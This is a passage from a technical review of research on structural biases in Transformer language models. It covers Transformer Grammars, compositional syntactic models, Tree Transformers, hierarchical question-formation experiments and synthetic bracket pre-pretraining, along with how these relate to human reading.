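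In 2025, Christian Clark, Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler trained Transformers with and without ALiBi and used each model's surprisal to predict human reading times. The model with ALiBi predicted them better. They suggest that ALiBi's mixture of fast and slow fading may help because different grammatical links span different distances.

Abishek Thamma and Micha Heilbron found nearly the opposite in the same year. They trained Transformers on a realistic amount of text for a child, and gave some of them a memory that faded as new words arrived. The fading memory improved next-word prediction and grammar test scores, but made the models' surprisal a worse predictor of reading times. This shows that a preference for recent words can make a language easier to learn without making a model's processing more like human reading. The two studies differ in how their models forget and in their training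 data, so we can't conclude that recency bias always helps or always hurts.

The agreement attraction experiments also suggest that a stronger preference for nearby words could be unhelpful, because nearness already affected the models' errors much more than people's.

Fading memory is more severe in linear models, because they must fit everything they have read into a fixed amount of space. When Allen-Zhu asked for one of five birth years with no unrelated text, all the linear models were at least 99% accurate. With 500 tokens of unrelated text mixed in, their accuracy fell to between 72% and 98%, while the Transformers stayed above 99%. The linear models had far more space than five names and years require, so lack of capacity can't explain the errors.

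The models had almost no trouble at the same length when the fact was a "special magic number" in a sentence unlike the surrounding text. People also tend to remember unusual items better, but Allen-Zhu didn't compare the models with human readers. The test concerns which facts models retain over hundreds of tokens, whereas a reader needs to remember two neighbouring words only long enough to combine them.

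## Transformers with built-in phrase structure

Canon layers mix neighbouring words whether or not they form a phrase. Some researchers have instead built Transformers that group words into constituents and compute a vector for each group. These models usually do better on grammar tests than ordinary Transformers of the same size. It is less clear whether the advantage matters for large models, or whether grouping words this way makes a model process sentences as people do.

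### A model that writes brackets

Sartran, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Grammars*, trained a Transformer to predict brackets as well as words. For "The tasty apple fell", the output is

( ( the tasty apple ) ( fell ) )

In the actual model, each bracket also has a label such as "noun phrase". The model handles the first phrase like this:

1. It predicts an opening bracket, then "the", "tasty" and "apple". As in an ordinary Transformer, the position of "apple" can attend to "tasty".
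2. It predicts the closing bracket, which the program enters into the sequence twice. At the first copy, attention reaches only the contents of the phrase that has just ended. The result is the vector for the whole phrase.
3. The second copy can attend to this vector and to earlier material outside any finished phrase. It predicts the next symbol, here another opening bracket.
4. At "fell", the model can attend to the phrase vector but not to "the", "tasty" or "apple".

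The same attention heads do all of this, and only the mask changes. Anything about the apple that helps predict later words must pass through one vector, so the model learns during training to put that information in the phrase vector.

This design nearly guarantees local composition in Liu and Neubig's sense, but words outside a phrase can still affect its vector. In "ate the tasty apple", the position of "apple" can attend to "ate", so "ate" can affect the vector for "the tasty apple" from the second layer on. Sartran and colleagues argue that passing outside context through the phrase vector has little benefit, because later words can usually attend to that context directly.

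The model learns from sentences that people or a parser have bracketed. To estimate a sentence's probability, the researchers add up its probabilities under 300 possible trees from a separate parser.

Sartran and colleagues trained three models with 252 million parameters, 100 copies of each, on about 40 million words of news text. They tested whether the models' probabilities followed the patterns that grammar predicts. The Transformer Grammar averaged 82.5%, compared with 80.2% for a model with the same brackets but ordinary attention and 69.5% for a model with words alone. Most of the gain came from the brackets, and only about two points came from forcing the model to compose phrases. The brackets also had to be correct, since the Transformer Grammar's score fell to between 52% and 57% when the researchers rearranged the trees.

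Replacing words with phrase vectors made prediction worse on whole documents. The Transformer Grammar had a perplexity of 26.3, compared with 23.1 for the words-only model and 22.1 for the model with brackets and ordinary attention. It was especially poor at predicting rare words and words that had appeared in an earlier sentence, probably because the model keeps only a single vector for each finished sentence, which may not preserve a particular name.

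### Composing inside the Transformer or outside it

A Transformer Grammar composes phrases with its ordinary layers, so the number of layers limits how many levels of nesting it can combine. For example, the prepositional phrase "in the tasty apple" contains the noun phrase "the tasty apple". In the first layer, the inner closing bracket gathers "the", "tasty" and "apple". In that layer, the outer closing bracket can attend only to the inner bracket's starting vector, which is the same for every noun phrase. Information about the apple reaches the outer bracket in the second layer, and "the worm in the tasty apple" needs a third. In general, a word inside d nested phrases needs at least d layers to affect the outermost phrase vector.

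Alternatively, a separate, smaller network can combine the vectors of a phrase's parts into one vector, which enters the main Transformer as if it were a word's starting vector. The small network can use its own output as a part of a larger phrase, so there is no fixed limit on how deeply phrases can nest.

*A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (Zhao, Xve and colleagues, 2025) compared both methods. It also varied whether every phrase had exactly two parts, whether the model wrote opening brackets or only closing ones, and whether later words could still attend to the parts of a finished phrase. This gave 16 designs, each about the size of the smallest GPT-2. The table shows four of these designs and two models without composition. The summary and dialogue scores measure overlap with text written by people.

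| Model | Perplexity | Grammar tests | Summaries | Dialogue | Milliseconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 17.3 | 64.1 | 18.8 | 10.4 | 5.6 |
| Words and brackets, no composition | 20.0 | 73.1 | 20.9 | 11.0 | 50.9 |
| Composed inside, parts visible | 18.1 | 78.1 | 20.8 | 10.4 | 70.2 |
| Composed inside, parts hidden | 22.3 | 75.6 | 18.1 | 9.2 | 84.1 |
| Separate network, parts visible | 20.5 | 80.1 | 20.3 | 10.6 | 26.1 |
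| Separate network, parts hidden | 24.2 | 82.4 | 16.0 | 9.0 | 27.8 |

The design with the best grammar score was among the worst on every other measure except speed. Hiding the parts of a phrase increased perplexity in every comparison and lowered the summary and dialogue scores. It raised grammar scores in most designs, but lowered them when the Transformer itself composed phrases that could have more than two parts. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the parts visible for most purposes. All the models with brackets had higher perplexity than the words-only model, although the bracketed models' perplexities are upper limits because the calculation includes only some of the possible trees.

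The separate network worked well only when it had two parts to combine. With larger groups, its grammar scores fell to between 41 and 52. Both designs in the table that use it split every phrase in two. The splitting method would turn "(the tasty apple)" into "((the tasty) apple)", which isn't how most linguists would divide it. The network worked well even with such splits, so the exact grouping inside a short phrase may not matter much for these tests.

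Explicit composition again added less than the brackets did. A model that wrote closing brackets for two-part phrases but didn't compose them scored 78.6 on grammar, while matching models that did compose them scored between 77.5 and 82.4. Models with brackets placed without regard to grammar scored 54.2 and 42.5, so the benefit of brackets doesn't come just from processing longer sequences.

The improvement in the summaries is harder to interpret because the models with brackets received a parser's analysis of the document they had to summarise, while the words-only model received just the text. The models with brackets were also about 5 to 15 times slower, partly because they had to evaluate several possible trees as they generated text.

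Links between words may be a better structure to add than constituents. *Dependency Transformer Grammars* (2024) uses such links and reports better perplexity and grammar scores than models based on constituents.

### Letting the model find the phrases

Parsers make mistakes, and many languages have little annotated text, so a model that discovered phrases by itself would be more useful. The Tree Transformer, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, tries to do this without brackets. It multiplies each attention weight by the estimated probability that the two words belong to the same constituent. This probability is the product of the links between neighbouring words from one to the other. If, for example, the link between "the" and "tasty" is 0.5 and the link between "tasty" and "apple" is 0.9, the weight between "the" and "apple" is multiplied by 0.45. Links get stronger with each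 layer, so small groups gradually merge into larger ones:

new link = old link + (1 − old link) × link proposed by this layer

In *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency*, Ginn (2024) trained a BERT-sized Tree Transformer on 51 million tokens and examined the groups it formed. The link values were close to 0.5 in the first layer, 0.75 in the second and 0.875 in the third. The formula gives exactly these values if every word is equally likely to join its left or right neighbour, so the model had learned only very weak preferences.

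Some of the model's groupings were also odd. In simple sentences, it joined "the" to its noun before joining the noun to the verb about 93% of the time, as linguists would expect. But when an adjective came before the noun, it joined "the" to the adjective first in about 82% of cases. It kept a relative clause together only about 5% of the time. Ginn suspects the model may simply tend to join the first two words of a sentence.

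Ginn also fine-tuned the models to detect agreement errors. In the training sentences, checking the verb against its subject gave the same answer as checking it against the nearest noun before it. The harder tests had sentences where only checking against the subject gave the right answer, such as "the turtle that loves these happy cats ponders". The table gives F1 scores, which balance false alarms against missed errors.

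| Model | Sentences like the training data | Only the subject rule works | Same, with deep nesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, untrained at the start | 95.9 | 67.4 | 56.1 |
| Tree Transformer, untrained at the start | 96.6 | 66.1 | 55.9 |
| BERT, pretrained | 96.0 | 65.5 | 54.6 |
| Tree Transformer, pretrained | 96.2 | 66.7 | 57.4 |

For the first column, the training data came from the same mix of sentences as the test data and wasn't limited to sentences that fit both rules. The Tree Transformer's advantages are too small to suggest that it had learned a useful grammar. It was pretrained on far less text than BERT, which may have held it back. Ginn tested only one grammatical pattern in English.

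Ginn's experiment shows that a model whose architecture allows for phrases doesn't necessarily learn them. This is consistent with the results for Transformer Grammars, because those models learn from correct trees, whereas a Tree Transformer has to find the trees while learning to predict words.

### Linear and hierarchical rules

Whether a Transformer needs a built-in bias depends on what it would learn without one. Researchers often test this by having models turn statements into questions. For "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait", moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main verb's auxiliary to the front gives the correct question, because they are the same word. The two rules give different results for "My walrus who doesn't sing does move". Moving the main verb's auxiliary gives the correct question, "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?", while moving the first auxiliary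 gives "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?"

Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, trained small Transformers only on questions that fitted both a linear rule, based on word order, and a rule based on phrase structure. On new sentences where the two rules gave different results, the models produced the correct first word a median of 0.03% of the time. The models also tended to follow linear rules for verb tense, negation and words like "himself". Petty and Frank concluded that large models' success on grammar tests came mainly from their training data.

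*Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that this result depended heavily on how the models were trained. Petty and Frank had used three layers and stopped early, based on performance on familiar kinds of sentence. Murty and colleagues trained for 300,000 steps, continuing long after the models had mastered such sentences. With the best number of layers, average accuracy on the new questions rose from below 40% at the usual stopping point to just under 90%. Models with very few or very many layers learned the hierarchical rule less often.

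The training task also affects which rule a model learns. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five tasks and found that only ordinary language modelling consistently led to the hierarchical rule. That task requires the model to predict every word of the original sentence as well as the question. One rule based on phrases may account for all those words more simply than a separate linear rule for each pattern.

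The linear rule doesn't disappear, though. Ahuja and colleagues took a partly trained model that answered 30% of the new questions correctly and switched off different sets of its attention heads. Switching off one set left a network that was always right, and switching off another left one that was always wrong. Both networks remained detectable through most of training, so the final model's behaviour seems to reflect competition between the two rules.

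Training data can determine whether a model learns a hierarchical rule. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) varied the sentences that a model had to copy while it was learning to form questions. None of the 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule when no copied sentence had a clause inside its subject, but most runs favoured it when every copied sentence did. With some mixtures of simple and complex sentences, runs learned different rules depending on their random starting point.

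A built-in bias toward phrase structure can still help. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) replaced some attention with a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. This suits nested phrases, because the last phrase to open is normally the first to close. The model learned to use the stack without any syntax trees in its training data.

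The best version, with about 200,000 parameters, produced the whole question correctly 32% of the time on average, while earlier models typically scored 0%. An ordinary Transformer of the same size tended to choose the correct first word, but not to produce the rest of the question by the hierarchical rule. Even with the stack, the best version still tended to follow a linear rule for verb tense. The evidence suggests that a structural bias can help a small model learn the right rule from ambiguous examples, but that ordinary Transformers can also learn it with suitable data and enough training.

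### Practising on brackets before text

Researchers can also give an ordinary Transformer a structural bias by training it on artificial sequences before any real text. In *Injecting structural hints*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023) trained GPT-2-sized models on a billion tokens of matching brackets, then on Wikipedia in English, Japanese or Basque. Some sequences had nested pairs, as in "( [ ] )", while others allowed pairs to cross, as in "( [ ) ]". The distances between matching brackets were similar in both kinds of sequence.

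Training on nested brackets led to better predictions of all three languages than training on random tokens did, but crossing brackets worked better still. Adding just 1% of crossing material to the nested sequences also helped. Phrases in a tree are nested, so nested brackets should have worked best if the main benefit came from phrase structure. Human languages contain some crossing links, but training on crossing brackets may also teach a model a more general skill, such as finding a related token far away.

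*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results on a larger scale. A model with one billion parameters, first trained briefly on crossing brackets, needed 33% fewer training tokens in total to predict text as well as a normally trained model, and it did better on grammar tests. In smaller models, attention heads that had learned the brackets remained important for grammar after training on English.

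However, *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) reports that a warm-up on grids of changing cells also helps language models. Each cell's next value depends on its neighbours, so the grids follow rules but contain no nested phrases. This warm-up reduced perplexity on real text by up to 6% and worked better than a similar warm-up on ordinary text. A benefit from training on artificial data is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a model has learned something about phrases.

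### What remains at larger scale

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested this kind of training on models with up to 7 billion parameters and up to 100 billion tokens of real training data. For models of up to 3 billion parameters, they tried 12 combinations of model size and training data. In nine of these combinations, training on crossing brackets raised the average score on ten general tests by at least 0.6 points. At 3 billion parameters, this training saved at least 21 billion tokens. But better general scores didn't consistently go with better grammar scores. The gains came only from artificial tasks that made models better at retrieving words from much earlier in a text.

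A month later, *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) questioned whether the method is worthwhile. When total computation was fixed, using part of it on artificial data never gave better predictions of real text than using it all on real text, even when the models had to reread the same 100 million tokens. In a repeat of the cellular experiment, the artificial data initially reduced perplexity by 5.4%. Giving the token vectors smaller random starting values improved both models, but it helped the model without artificial training more, which eliminated the difference between them.

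When Stern and colleagues added the artificial training to a fixed amount of real text, it helped with 50 or 100 million tokens, but not with a billion. They note that Yamaguchi and colleagues reported better scores on tests, not better prediction of text, and didn't vary the starting values. Yamaguchi and colleagues also ran most combinations only once. Their results suggest that a lasting practical benefit is possible, but neither study gives much reason to think that large models need a bias towards phrases.

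There is almost no comparable evidence for explicit phrase structure. Sartran and colleagues' 252-million-parameter model scored 82.5% on grammar tests, compared with 79.7% for the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. But Chinchilla dates from 2022, was trained without trees, and was built to do much more than analyse news sentences. The same design is expensive to test at the size of current models because it needs parsed text and generates slowly.

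### Do phrase vectors make a model read as people do?

Children also form questions by the hierarchical rule, which is one reason DuSell and Cotterell suggest their networks might be better models of how people acquire grammar. But two learners can reach the same rule in different ways, and DuSell and Cotterell didn't compare their models with human reading times or brain activity. A high grammar score also doesn't show how a model processes sentences, only which ones it gives higher probability.

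Transformer Grammars create a phrase vector only when the phrase ends, whereas Shain and colleagues found that the brain's language areas respond about as strongly to coherent but unfinished phrases as to complete ones. This difference between the models and people is partial, because "apple" can attend to "tasty" before the phrase ends.

These models could nevertheless help explain how people understand swapped words. In a Transformer Grammar, position encoding depends on a token's depth in the tree, and the three words in "(the tasty apple)" have the same depth. The first layer would therefore compute the same phrase vector at the closing bracket for "(the tasty apple)" and "(the apple tasty)". Word order can matter in later layers, because each word can attend only to earlier ones. But Sartran and colleagues found that removing position information entirely left the grammar score almost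 unchanged, at 82.8%.

A model can use syntax to decide which words belong together and still be fairly insensitive to their order within a phrase. Grouping words this way only helps if the model puts the brackets in the right places, which may be difficult when the words are out of order. Researchers could test this by giving a Transformer Grammar the swapped and backward sentences from the brain-imaging experiments and comparing the brackets it predicts with those for the original sentences.
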